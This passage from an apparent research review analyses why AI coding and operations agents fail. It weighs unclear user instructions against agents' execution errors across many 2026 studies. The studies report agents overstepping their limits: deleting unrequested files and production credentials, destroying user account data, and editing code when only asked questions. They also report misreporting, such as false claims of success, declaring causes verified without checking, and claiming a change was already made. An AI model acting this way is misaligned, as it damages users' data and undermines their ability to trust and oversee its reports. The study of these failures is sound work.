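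Comparisons between models support the same conclusion. On the same programming tasks in MetaGPT, GPT-4o had 39% fewer "system design" failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two open models differed even more, with CodeLlama disobeying the task in 170 of its 200 runs and Qwen2.5-Coder in 47. If a better model avoids a failure given the same text, the text alone wasn't enough to cause it.

When both systems used GPT-4o, MetaGPT had at least 60% fewer failures than ChatDev in each of the first two categories, but 1.56 times as many in the third, which covers checking. Both systems received the same user requests but gave their agents different built-in instructions. The result therefore supports the argument about design and gives no reason to think that users should have written better requests.

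Cemri and colleagues also tried two fixes to ChatDev, testing each on 32 small programming tasks, such as writing a body mass index calculator. The original system completed 25.0% of the tasks, and a version with clearer descriptions of the agents' roles completed 34.4%. In a separate version, the agents revised their work until the one playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the work satisfied every review. That version completed 40.6%. In the main text, they describe this change as adding a check on the high-level objective.

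The three results amount to 8, 11 and 13 tasks out of 32. Gains of three and five tasks could easily be chance. The new prompts also told the testing agent to look for edge cases, so it is hard to say how much of the first gain came from clearer roles.

A second experiment used 200 arithmetic problems and repeated each condition six times, so its results are more reliable. A clearer prompt with a new section on verification raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75% with GPT-4 and from 84.25% to 89.00% with GPT-4o. A team of three agents, one of which checked the others, did about as well as the new prompt with GPT-4o but brought no reliable gain with GPT-4. Better instructions helped, but again they were the developers' instructions, and part of the change was telling the agent to check its work.

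### Microsoft's 170 failed runs

MAST doesn't identify which of several failures ruined a run. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) address this by giving each run a single cause. Their annotators marked every failure in a log, then picked out the *critical failure*, the earliest one from which the agent did not recover, and assigned it to one of nine categories. Three annotators labelled 30 of the runs independently and reached an average kappa of 0.89.

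The 170 runs come from four groups:

- 39 from τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from a shop's customers
- 42 from Flash, a Microsoft system that diagnoses recurring incidents in cloud services
- 44 from Magentic-One, a team of agents for web and file tasks
- 45 from earlier collections of failed runs, including MAST

Barke and colleagues give percentages for each group separately. The table below converts them to numbers of runs and adds them up. One run is missing because the last group's percentages add up to only 97.7%.

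| Cause of the critical failure | Runs | Share of 170 |
|---|---|---|
| Under-specified intent (the agent lacked information it needed) | 21 | 12% |
| Misread intent (the agent misunderstood the goal and made a wrong plan) | 13 | 8% |
| Not following the instructions or the plan | 41 | 24% |
| Inventing, altering or leaving out information | 17 | 10% |
| Invalid call to a tool | 1 | 1% |
| Misreading a tool's output | 52 | 31% |
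| No tool for the request, a block by safety or access rules, or a system failure | 24 | 14% |

The four causes from "not following the instructions" to "misreading a tool's output" are execution errors, and they account for 65% of the runs. Under-specified intent accounts for 12%. Specification errors account for 20% if they also include misread intent, which assumes that the user's wording caused every misreading of intent.

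The last row is harder to classify. If a server is down or the agent has no tool for the job, a perfect executor would fail too. Strictly, these are specification errors, because the instruction relied on a false assumption about the environment. Including them raises the share to 34%. But someone reviewing the instruction beforehand would probably not have predicted a server failure, so this wider figure is of little use in judging the value of specification review.

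The rule for choosing the critical failure may also shift blame away from the specification. Suppose a vague request leads an agent to guess wrong, and the agent then ignores an error message that would have corrected the guess. Because the agent could have recovered from the vague request, annotators would label ignoring the message as the critical failure. The rule could matter a lot in long runs with many errors. The annotators marked 295 failures in the 44 Magentic-One runs, almost seven per run.

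### Why benchmarks hide specification errors

The pooled share of 12% also depends heavily on which runs the researchers included. Under-specified intent caused 33% of the failures in τ-bench and 19% in Flash, but none in the other two groups.

Those two groups consist almost entirely of benchmark tasks. A program or a stranger has to be able to grade a benchmark task, so it is usually a complete question with one right answer. If a question leaves out something essential, other researchers will treat that as a defect and correct or remove the question. The answer key also defines success. A user might have wanted the program to run on an old phone, but if the key doesn't test for that, nobody records a failure. Benchmarks thus remove most unstated preferences before the agent starts.

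A short request can be complete enough if everybody knows what it means. MAST's programming tasks included chess, tic-tac-toe and Sudoku, and Cemri and colleagues chose them partly because descriptions and solutions are easy to find online. "Write a chess game" leaves out the rules of chess, but the agent can supply them. It could not supply a hairdresser's rules for cancelled bookings in the same way. When benchmark designers omit something on purpose, as in the ribbon problem, the task is to spot the omission, so missing it is an execution error.

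τ-bench works differently. A language model plays the customer, with private instructions about what the customer wants, and reveals them in the course of a conversation. The agent therefore starts with an incomplete request and may act before it has heard everything. Barke and colleagues ran 115 of these tasks with GPT-4o. Of the 39 that failed, 13 did so because the agent lacked information. A good shop assistant might have obtained some of it by asking another question. If perfect execution includes asking, many of the 13 are execution errors, and τ-bench's specification share could be far below 33%.

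Flash may be the best guide to ordinary work, since its tasks are real incidents and its agents follow troubleshooting guides written for practical use. But its 19% comes from 8 of 42 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 33%. Larger samples of tasks that nobody designed for grading have to come from logs of real coding sessions and incident reports.

Automatic labelling may also hide specification errors. Barke and colleagues built a tool that derives rules from an agent's instructions and tools, lists the steps that broke them, and passes the list to a model that judges the cause. On τ-bench the model chose the right category in 47% of cases overall, but in none of the cases of under-specified intent, probably because a missing instruction gives the tool no rule to check.

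Barke and colleagues ran the tool on 1,022 MAST logs, and the most common cause it identified was failure to follow the instructions or the plan. This is weak evidence that specification errors are rare in MAST, because the model judging the logs might have missed them. Most of MAST's own labels also come from a model, so they may have the same weakness.

### Do newer models fail differently?

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 runs with newer models. The runs came from ITBench, a benchmark for IT work, and the agents had to find the causes of simulated outages in cloud software. On average, Google's Gemini 3 Flash found 75.5% of the causes, Kimi K2 28.6% and GPT-OSS-120B 12.4%.

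Failed runs had an average of 2.6 failure modes with Gemini, 4.7 with Kimi and 5.3 with GPT-OSS. Several kinds of execution error were much rarer with Gemini, the stronger model. GPT-OSS acted against its own reasoning in 94% of runs, compared with 31% for Gemini, and lost the conversation history in 24% of runs, compared with none for Gemini. If this trend continues, specification errors will make up a growing share of the remaining failures, even if their number stays the same.

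Gemini's remaining failures were mostly failures to check. Sebin and colleagues name incorrect verification, in which agents declared that they had found the cause without confirming it, as the strongest predictor of failure for all three models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a related paper on the same benchmark, reports higher rates of this error in failed runs than in successful ones: 66% versus 14% with one model, 83% versus 43% with another and 94% versus 50% with the third. By contrast, repeated steps, the most common label in MAST, occurred in more than 90% of Kimi's successful runs. The label often describes something harmless, since an engineer watching a service recover also checks the same measurement several times.

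Jha and colleagues also ran the same scenarios repeatedly, which tests the specification more directly than any label does. With Gemini, at least one run found the right answer in 89% of the scenarios, but every run did so in only 51%. In the other 38%, some runs succeeded and others failed, so unless the successes were lucky guesses, those failures were execution errors. A specification error could plausibly explain the failures only in the 11% of scenarios where every run failed.

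Jha and colleagues found that many of these agents failed because they never fetched the relevant evidence, although it existed, and that agents seldom ignored evidence once they had it. The evidence was discoverable, in Paltenghi and Chandra's sense, so the agents were responsible for finding it.

### Faults in the agent software itself

Some failures begin in the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools, rather than in the user's instruction or the model's choices. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Mehil Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) studied such faults in 40 open-source projects. They sampled 385 of 13,602 problem reports and code changes and sorted them into 34 types. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0%) and changes in other software the project depended on (21.9%).

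In both cases, the developers had typically made false assumptions about their program's environment. For example, a program that expects a model to reply in a certain format might crash when the reply has an extra field. A user can run into such a fault even with a perfect instruction, and reading the instruction wouldn't reveal it.

These percentages describe faults that developers found in code, not runs that failed, so they can't be added to those from MAST or Microsoft. Shah, Morovati and colleagues also left out some of the most relevant cases by removing feature requests, users' setup mistakes and problems that nobody could reproduce. As with the older software studies, some of the feature requests may have been unstated preferences. Some of the unreproducible problems may have been execution errors by a model that behaves differently on each run.

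### What annotators' agreement establishes

Kappas of 0.88 and 0.89 are high, which means that people who have learned the definitions in MAST or in Microsoft's scheme will usually give the same log the same labels. The percentages therefore don't depend much on who did the labelling.

But the annotators reached this agreement partly by changing the categories. MAST's agreement rose from 0.24 to 0.92 in one round of revision, which included merging and deleting failure modes. This is a reasonable way to build a taxonomy, but it favours distinctions that are easy to see in a log. Annotators can easily see that an agent repeated a step, but it is much harder to tell whether a better prompt would have prevented it, and neither group had to answer that question. The samples were also small, with MAST's 0.88 based on ten logs.

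Agreement within one scheme also doesn't carry over to another. Barke and colleagues report that their nine categories don't match MAST's one to one, and that four have no counterpart in MAST. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) presents a third taxonomy, for agents that hold private information and work for different people. It also matches MAST only approximately, and some of MAST's failure modes change meaning when runs are judged by what a particular person wanted.

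Model judges can attribute the same failure to different causes even when they use the same definitions. In an experiment for *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing multi-agent systems, researchers gave three models the agents' final answers, the correct answers and one set of failure definitions. The models disagreed about the causes of some failures.

The most serious limit is that annotators see only the log, which contains what the person asked for but seldom everything the person wanted. Suppose an agent deletes 4,000 accounts exactly as instructed, but doesn't send a warning email that the manager expected and didn't mention. Three careful annotators may read the log and all agree that nothing went wrong.

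## What agents do when an instruction leaves something out

Researchers study omissions by experiment because they are rarely visible in logs. They write a complete instruction, remove part of it or make it vague, and give both versions to agents. The complete version defines what the imaginary user wants, so researchers can measure how much worse agents do after each omission.

In these experiments, agents often guessed when an instruction was ambiguous, though some asked far more questions than others. When an instruction left out a restriction, they usually finished the task and broke the restriction, and they almost never asked whether there was one.

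### Why instructions are never complete

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares instructing an AI system with hiring a person. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Such a contract would align the agent's interests perfectly with the employer's, but writing one is routinely impossible. Even a contract that looks complete, such as one promising $200 for 100 pounds of peas delivered next Tuesday, leaves out exceptions that both sides assume. Neither side means it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

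People can't foresee every circumstance, and thinking through even the foreseeable ones may take more effort than it is worth. Some of what they want is also too hard to describe or measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the same limits apply to the reward functions used to score outcomes for a learning system. These limits apply equally to written instructions.

Incomplete contracts still work because law and custom supply *implied terms*. Suppose a company pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase because she knows she could lose money, her job or her good name if she broke it. A robot that earns points only for moving boxes would knock it over.

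Implied terms also help explain why people leave out what is most obvious to them. They rarely need to say it to other people, just as the manager never had to ask a colleague for the warning email.

A fixed list of customs wouldn't solve the problem. If the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, the worker should perhaps break the vase to save time. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need to be able to predict what a community would disapprove of in a given situation. Language models have since learned a lot about this from text, and an agent today would probably avoid breaking the vase. Unstated private preferences are a harder problem for agents, because a model can't learn from internet text that one particular company gives departing customers thirty days' notice.

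### Optimising an objective that omits something

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves how harmful an omission can be under certain assumptions. It models the world as a set of attributes, each a number measuring something a person values. The person's utility rises with each attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The person can include only some of the attributes in the robot's objective, and the robot then maximizes that objective without regard for anything else.

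If the robot settles in some final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could still improve the objective by lowering an omitted attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise a named one, so it would not have settled.

This need not be a disaster, because the gains might outweigh the losses. The main theorem gives the condition under which they don't. The condition is that, for every level of utility, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. (In mathematical terms, the set of possible states with at least that utility is compact.) If this holds and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, the robot will eventually push utility below any given level. The condition typically holds when each attribute matters less the more of it there is.

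Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, because the other two are harder to measure. The table shows this case with an invented starting point.

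| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout, but utility peaks at 20 and then falls below where it started. Utility would also end at 14.1 if the objective named a different pair of attributes. It would end at 17.3 if the objective named three of the four, so a reviewer who notices one missing item can reduce the loss in this example. The losses here are limited because pushing an attribute below zero frees no resources. Under the theorem's full conditions, a single remaining omission is enough to cause an unlimited loss.

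One of two remedies is to forbid the robot from changing anything the objective doesn't mention. Every gain in a suitably chosen objective is then a real gain, but the rule can be very restrictive. In the example, diversity and well-being already take up 98 of the 100 units, so the robot could not improve anything.

The other remedy is to let the person check the results regularly and change the objective or switch the robot off. If the robot wastes no resources and moves slowly enough between checks, the person can guarantee an improvement by always naming the attributes that currently matter most. This is a form of output review, since the person has to see what the robot has done.

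### How closely agents fit the theorem

A typical agent stops when its task is done, but the theorem is about a robot that continues until it can make no further improvement. In the example, a robot that stopped early would have helped. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) accordingly lists the theorem among works that propose limiting how hard a system optimises.

The robot also has no information about the person's wishes beyond the objective. A language model can guess many of those wishes, which makes agents safer than the theorem suggests.

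But agents can do harm in ways the theorem doesn't cover. The robot damages what the objective omits because doing so frees resources, whereas an agent that deletes the wrong branch of a codebase gains nothing and has just mistaken one branch for another. The theorem is therefore a good argument against giving a powerful optimiser a fixed objective and leaving it unsupervised, but we can't use it to predict how often today's agents will fail.

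### When the target is unclear

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested agents on 69 kinds of routine operations work, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. For each kind, they wrote a fully explicit instruction and derived 31 variants from it, making 2,208 prompts. The variants differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the object, and whether a mistake would stay contained or reach a shared or production system. The environment and the correct action stayed the same across each set of variants.

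A program compared the state of the system before and after each run. It recorded a *safe success* if the agent did the intended thing to the intended object and nothing more.

Results depended most on how precisely the instruction identified the object. When the instruction named the object in full, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe successes, and in 9.6% the agent acted on a wrong object. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one", safe successes fell to 8.6% and wrong targets rose to 75.1%. Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, lowering safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%.

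These percentages exclude runs in which the agent didn't act, but the pattern is similar when those runs are included. Agents acted in about 71% of runs with a precise target and 60% with the vaguest one. As a share of all runs, safe successes fell from about 48% to 5%, and wrong targets rose from 7% to 45%.

The test's design partly explains the fall in safe successes. If three branches fit the description and nothing shows which one the user means, even a perfect agent can only guess or ask. It is more telling that agents still acted in 60% of these runs. They acted almost as often when a mistake could spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

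Most of the agents ran on small models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and Ji and colleagues had turned off the prompts that ask users to approve each action. Stronger models may well guess less often, and users asked to approve each step would catch some wrong guesses.

### Missing goals, context and constraints

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They adapted 48 tasks and wrote seven versions of each. One version was complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints (such as which files are off limits) were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models on every version in each of four harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

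In the table, *completion* means the agent did the work, *compliance* means it kept to the constraints of the complete version, and *success* requires both. Tokens are the units of text that a model processes, and users often pay by the token.

| Version of the instruction | Completion | Compliance | Success | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 107,000 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 127,000 |
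| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 120,000 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,000 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 126,000 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,000 |

Agents seldom completed the task when they had no clear goal. Some of these runs were incomplete because the agent reasonably stopped to ask a question and the experiment provided nobody to answer it.

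Huang and colleagues associate gaps in context mainly with higher cost, perhaps because agents used more tokens to find and compare possible sources. But these gaps also lowered completion by an average of 51 percentage points, nearly as much as gaps in the goal, which lowered it by 57.

When the instruction left out constraints, agents completed as many tasks as with the full instruction, but every completed run broke a constraint. Huang and colleagues judged the agents by rules that the instruction no longer contained, so this result doesn't show that the agents were reckless. The test environments also included tools that could break those rules. In one scheduling task, for example, the full instruction prohibited access to certain material, and the incomplete version omitted this rule. An agent that did exactly what the instruction said could easily have broken the rule too, so by the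 counterfactual test many of these failures are specification errors. They are also hard to notice afterwards, because the work looks finished.

Skill with complete instructions didn't carry over to incomplete ones. Of the five models, the two GPT models had the highest success rates on the complete versions but ranked fourth and fifth on the incomplete ones. Successes like those in Monperrus's experiment are therefore weak evidence of how the same agent will handle a specification with gaps.

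Since nobody answered the agents' questions, Huang and colleagues estimated what the answers would have been worth. For each run they calculated

(1 − C) × J + C × F

where C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the average success of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. In other words, they kept the result of every run without a question, and assumed that an agent that asked would then have done as well as with a complete instruction.

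On this estimate, answers would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. Since average success on the complete tasks was 76.5%, the 3.2-point gain implies that agents asked in only about 4% of the runs with missing constraints. The same reasoning gives roughly a third of the runs with a missing goal. Agents asked about constraints less often because a missing constraint is harder to notice than a missing goal, as the instruction can still look normal.

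### Stating what is off limits

If agents don't ask about constraints, people can try to state them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this helps. In one scenario, a user casually asks an agent to clean up a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, but another holds the only copy of the login details for a production database. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model, deleted all five.

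Qu and colleagues wrote 76 such scenarios in two versions, identical except that only one stated what the user had authorised. Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 took out-of-scope actions in none of the runs with the statement and 17.1% of the runs without it. Removing the statement also raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7.

The average benefit is probably smaller. Qu and colleagues chose these scenarios by hand and treat the differences as an upper bound. When they also varied features such as the prompt's style and the number of distracting files, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6.

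The harness made a larger difference than the statement. Sonnet 4.6 took out-of-scope actions in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness that asks before continuing. The tests ran with Claude Code's permission checks disabled, which puts it at a disadvantage in this comparison. OpenHands also completed slightly more of the tasks, 74.8% against 69.9%, although its figures exclude runs that timed out.

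The wording of a limit may matter less than whether the instruction states one. A pilot study for *ScopeBench* (2026) gave agents the same limits either in a short casual message or in a formal document with separate sections for what was in and out of scope. The wording made no significant difference to how often agents broke the limits.

People can't state every limit, partly because some would never occur to them. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had a simulated user continue 100 real coding sessions by asking only questions, such as "why is this slow?". Agents running on recent models edited files in 6 to 31 of the 100 sessions, depending on the model. When the user asked how feasible a change was, one agent replied that it had already made the change.

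A human checked ten of these verdicts and disagreed with three, in which the agent had changed only comments or documents, so the rate of edits that matter is probably lower. Still, few users would think to tell an agent not to change anything when they ask it a question. These failures are best classed as execution errors, because nobody had asked for an edit and a perfect executor would have only answered the question.

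### Is a wrong guess the user's error or the agent's?

Suppose a user writes "delete the stale branch" when three branches are stale, and the agent deletes the wrong one. As with "delete the inactive accounts", whether this counts as a specification error depends on whether perfect execution includes asking which one the user meant. When the targets were vaguest, Ji and colleagues' agents acted on a wrong object in three-quarters of the runs in which they acted, and a researcher could defend classifying nearly all of those runs either way.

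If the instruction is at fault, the user should name the exact object, which Ji and colleagues call the easiest step users can take. If the agent is at fault, developers should change the model or the harness. Ji and colleagues suggest training models to ask when the target is unclear, giving them a built-in tool for asking, and requiring confirmation before irreversible actions. As a last defence, the operating system could block dangerous commands whatever the agent does.

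There is a strong case for treating a guess about an unclear target as the agent's error. Given the same set of prompts, agents running on DeepSeek V4 asked a question in 1.7% of runs, while those on Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% to 45%. The rate also varied by harness, with one small OpenAI model asking in 31.8% of runs in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and in 10.5% in an open-source one. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier.

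The agent can also notice the problem more easily than a reviewer can. "Delete the stale branch" seems precise to anyone who thinks there is only one stale branch. Someone has to list the branches to see the ambiguity, which the agent can do in a second. So even if researchers count such failures as specification errors, reviewing the instructions would often not prevent them.

When an instruction leaves out a constraint, nothing in the task prompts the agent to ask about it. The agent could ask every user whether anything is off limits, but users would list only what came to mind, which would leave out the constraint they forgot. Someone reviewing the specification is more likely to notice the omission if they know things the user doesn't. Otherwise, the remedies have to work without anybody thinking of the constraint in advance. Developers can make agents leave alone whatever the instruction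 doesn't mention, administrators can restrict what agents have access to, and people can inspect the results.

Telling agents to ask seems to help when something is visibly unclear. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) made three ambiguous versions of each of 750 programming problems, for example by changing "sort" to "organize", and told eleven coding agents and models to ask about unclear instructions rather than guess. On average, the questions in the first reply covered 77% to 87% of the key points about what the user wanted and 54% to 66% of the missing technical details, depending on the system.

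When the systems failed, they most often silently assumed a meaning and wrote the code. For example, CodeLlama took "organize" to mean sorting in ascending order, which the user hadn't specified.

Guessing at missing details instead of asking about them can greatly lower a model's success rate. In a separate test by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 89.02% of problems after clarification but only 8.94% when it worked directly from the ambiguous versions. The gap is somewhat artificial, because some of the ambiguous versions no longer contained the task. The full text of one was "I have a list of integers. Write a function to process them." No programmer could reliably guess from this that the function should add up the even numbers.

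### The cost of asking too often

Every question takes up the user's time, and an agent working overnight may have to wait until morning for an answer. Some agents also ask inefficiently. Li and colleagues found that GPT5-Coder needed an average of 1.5 turns of conversation for each missing detail it managed to clarify, while Qwen2.5-Coder needed 2.4. GPT5-Coder tended to ask its questions in one message, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder might ask about the type of data, wait for a reply, and then ask about the sorting order.

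Answering questions can still take less effort than writing a complete specification. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that parties to a contract sometimes leave terms open on purpose, because they expect to know more later and can renegotiate then. A user who waits for the agent's questions needs to decide only the cases that come up.

A simple rule is to ask when

p × H > q

where p is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, H is the harm a wrong guess would do, and q is the cost of the question. Suppose a question costs the user five minutes. If a wrong guess would take an hour to repair, the agent should ask whenever its guess has more than about an 8% chance of being wrong. If a wrong guess would destroy data that took 100 hours to produce, it should ask at anything above 0.1%.

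By this rule, agents should ask much more often when a mistake could spread or can't be undone, but Ji and colleagues found that the potential damage had almost no effect on how often agents asked. Agents could therefore become safer without asking more questions overall if they asked fewer about trivial matters and more about dangerous ones.

The rule also assumes that the user reads the question. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests, which Anthropic links to approval fatigue. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users approve carelessly. But if users think about only one request in ten, the requests prevent about a tenth of the harm they would if users thought about every one, and adding more requests could lower that fraction further.

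## How often agents break instructions they were given

Agents also break complete instructions. In the largest study of real coding sessions, the most common reason developers objected was that an agent had violated an explicit constraint. Unclear instructions caused between 15% and 42% of the problems, depending on how one counts the cases with no known cause. In three tests that checked explicit rules one by one, agents broke about a third or more of the rules.

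### What 16,118 objections were about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026, across 1,639 software projects. The developers had either published their chat logs or agreed to let a tool record them. About 60% of the sessions took place in a code editor such as Cursor and the rest on the command line, mostly with Claude Code.

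The researchers looked for episodes in which an agent departed from what a developer had asked for or meant, and the developer objected. OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 did most of the work, in three steps:

1. *Extraction.* The model read each session as a whole and wrote a record of every episode, with quotations from the conversation.
2. *Filtering.* In a second pass, it discarded records whose quotations did not support the claim, and kept 16,118 of 29,896. Many of the discarded records accused an agent of not doing something that it might have done outside the visible chat.
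3. *Labelling.* It labelled each remaining episode by form, cause, damage and resolution.

Two experts then checked 200 of the remaining records and accepted 93% as genuine.

Agents violated an explicit constraint in 38.33% of the episodes and misread what the developer wanted in 26.95%. They wrote faulty code in 17.82%, misdiagnosed a technical problem in 11.56%, went beyond the request in 10.20%, and botched a command in 2.87%. A further category covers false reports of success. The shares total more than 100% because 30% of the episodes fall into more than one category.

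The constraints that agents violated were often simple. Agents asked for confirmation after developers had told them not to, or marked tasks as done without the approval developers required. In a typical misreading, a developer asked "could we paginate?" and the agent built a page that loads more content as the user scrolls, so the developer asked how to get to the next page.

### The causes

| Cause | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
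|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to follow a clear instruction | 36.49% | 29.96% | 48.50% |
| Unknown | 26.85% | 28.97% | 22.94% |
| Underspecified instruction | 15.36% | 17.65% | 11.15% |
| Acting before looking at the project | 11.11% | 11.94% | 9.58% |
| Doing more than the developer asked | 9.47% | 10.65% | 7.29% |
| Losing track of earlier context | 4.30% | 4.37% | 4.18% |
| A default habit overriding a stated preference | 2.44% | 2.63% | 2.10% |

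Underspecified instructions are the only known cause that counts as a specification error under the counterfactual test, and some of those cases become execution errors if a perfect executor would have asked for clarification. They caused 15% of the episodes, or 21% of those with a known cause. If every unknown cause were also a specification error, the share would be 42%. That is too high, because the episodes with unknown causes include about half of those with faulty code, many of which were probably ordinary programming mistakes.

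Specification errors are most likely to be found among misread intentions, but Tang and colleagues trace only 44.10% of those misreadings to an underspecified request. They attribute 73.68% of the constraint violations to a failure to follow instructions, a label that applies when the instruction was clear and nothing more specific explains why the agent did not follow it. The label is enough to classify these violations as execution errors, but it doesn't explain what went wrong in the agent.

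### How reliable are the causes?

Cause was one of the hardest things to label. Two researchers independently labelled 100 episodes and chose the same causes for 65% of them and the same form of failure for 79%. GPT-5.4 matched the labels they finally agreed on in 72% of cases for cause and 84% for form.

Labelling mistakes alone probably don't hide a majority made up of specification errors. About 35% of all episodes would have to be specification errors that were given some other label, but the model's total error rate was 28%. Labelling mistakes and unknown causes together could hide such a majority.

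One published example shows why these failures are hard to label. A developer wanted users to be able to log in without passwords. The agent's changes to the cloud configuration replaced the database of user accounts and destroyed the existing data. After the developer complained, the agent proposed changes that would have deleted the accounts again. The failure is labeled as not following a clear instruction, but according to its description, the agent should have inferred the constraint once the data loss was visible. The first deletion looks more like a violation of a very obvious but unstated preference, and the second attempt looks like a broken instruction.

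The sampling also favours broken instructions, because it includes only problems that developers noticed and complained about in the chat. Tang and colleagues point out that people are more likely to complain about a violated constraint than about a small bug they can fix themselves. If an agent violates an unstated preference and the developer discovers this a week later, the log contains no objection.

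The filter may have added to this bias. One of its rules rejected claims of misread intentions when the developer had not visibly objected, but it had no equivalent rule for explicit instructions. The rule on intentions removed about 2,700 records, some of which may have been real misreadings. The true share of specification errors is therefore probably higher than 15%, though we can't estimate how much higher from these data.

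### Editor and command-line sessions

Constraint violations made up 49.49% of the episodes on the command line and 32.26% of those in editors. It would be easy to conclude that command-line agents are less obedient, but developers using them objected less often overall, at 5.1 episodes per 100 messages compared with 13.2 in editors. Multiplying these rates by the shares gives rough frequencies:

| Episodes per 100 user messages | Editor | Command line |
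|---|---|---|
| Violated constraints | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Underspecified instructions | 2.3 | 0.6 |

So violated constraints were less frequent on the command line, and they made up a larger share of problems there only because other problems decreased even more. This comparison is imperfect because users often assign more work in a single message on the command line, and the two groups used different agents for different tasks. The difference in shares remains when the researchers use only the data source that covers both settings, with 44.75% on the command line and 32.26% in the other setting.

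Most episodes did little harm. In 90.50% of them, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. Damage from command-line agents spread more widely than damage from editors. Of the command-line agents' damaging episodes, 31.03% affected the wider project, for instance by putting work on the wrong branch, and 7.82% affected external systems, compared with 12.70% and 1.60% for editors.

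### Are execution errors disappearing?

Developers objected less often between February 2025 and April 2026, when the trend line fell by about 12 episodes per 100 user messages. Part of this drop may be due to the growing number of command-line sessions, which have fewer episodes per message. Tang and colleagues don't report the drop separately for each setting.

Over the same period, constraint violations grew as a share of all episodes, both in editors and on the command line. Violations could still have become less frequent, because episodes overall did. For example, if episodes fell from 10 to 5 per 100 messages while the share of violations rose from 30% to 45%, violations would fall from 3 to 2.25 per 100 messages.

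The data are therefore compatible with execution errors becoming rarer, but they don't support the idea that specification errors are taking their place. The share of faulty code fell, and the share of misread intentions also fell slightly, with no significant trend within either setting. Results with newer models on ITBench suggested that specification errors would make up a growing share of failures as models improved. In these sessions, violations of stated constraints became more prominent instead.

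Tang and colleagues suggest that training may be the cause. Model developers can easily reward code that passes its tests, but it is harder to measure whether an agent followed a person's constraints.

### Checking rules one by one

We can't measure how often agents follow instructions from complaints, because developers rarely mention a rule that an agent obeyed and may not notice one that it broke. Three studies from 2026 check directly whether agents follow the rules they were given.

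Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (*Do They Do as They Are Told?*, 2026) examined context files, such as AGENTS.md, in which developers write instructions that the agent loads at the start of every session. They had a model turn the instructions into small checking programs and ran these on changes that agents had made in real projects. Across 2,053 instructions, the average compliance rate was 59.8%. Agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%.

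Measurement error may partly explain why agents appeared never to follow so many of the rules. Voria and colleagues inspected 94 of the checking programs and found that only 71.3% tested what the instruction said. The most common fault was treating an example in the instruction as a requirement, which could make a program reject every change even if agents always followed the rule. Other programs accepted changes that the rule didn't apply to, which would make compliance look too high. A quarter of the instructions also had only one change to check, so their compliance rate had to be 0% or 100%.

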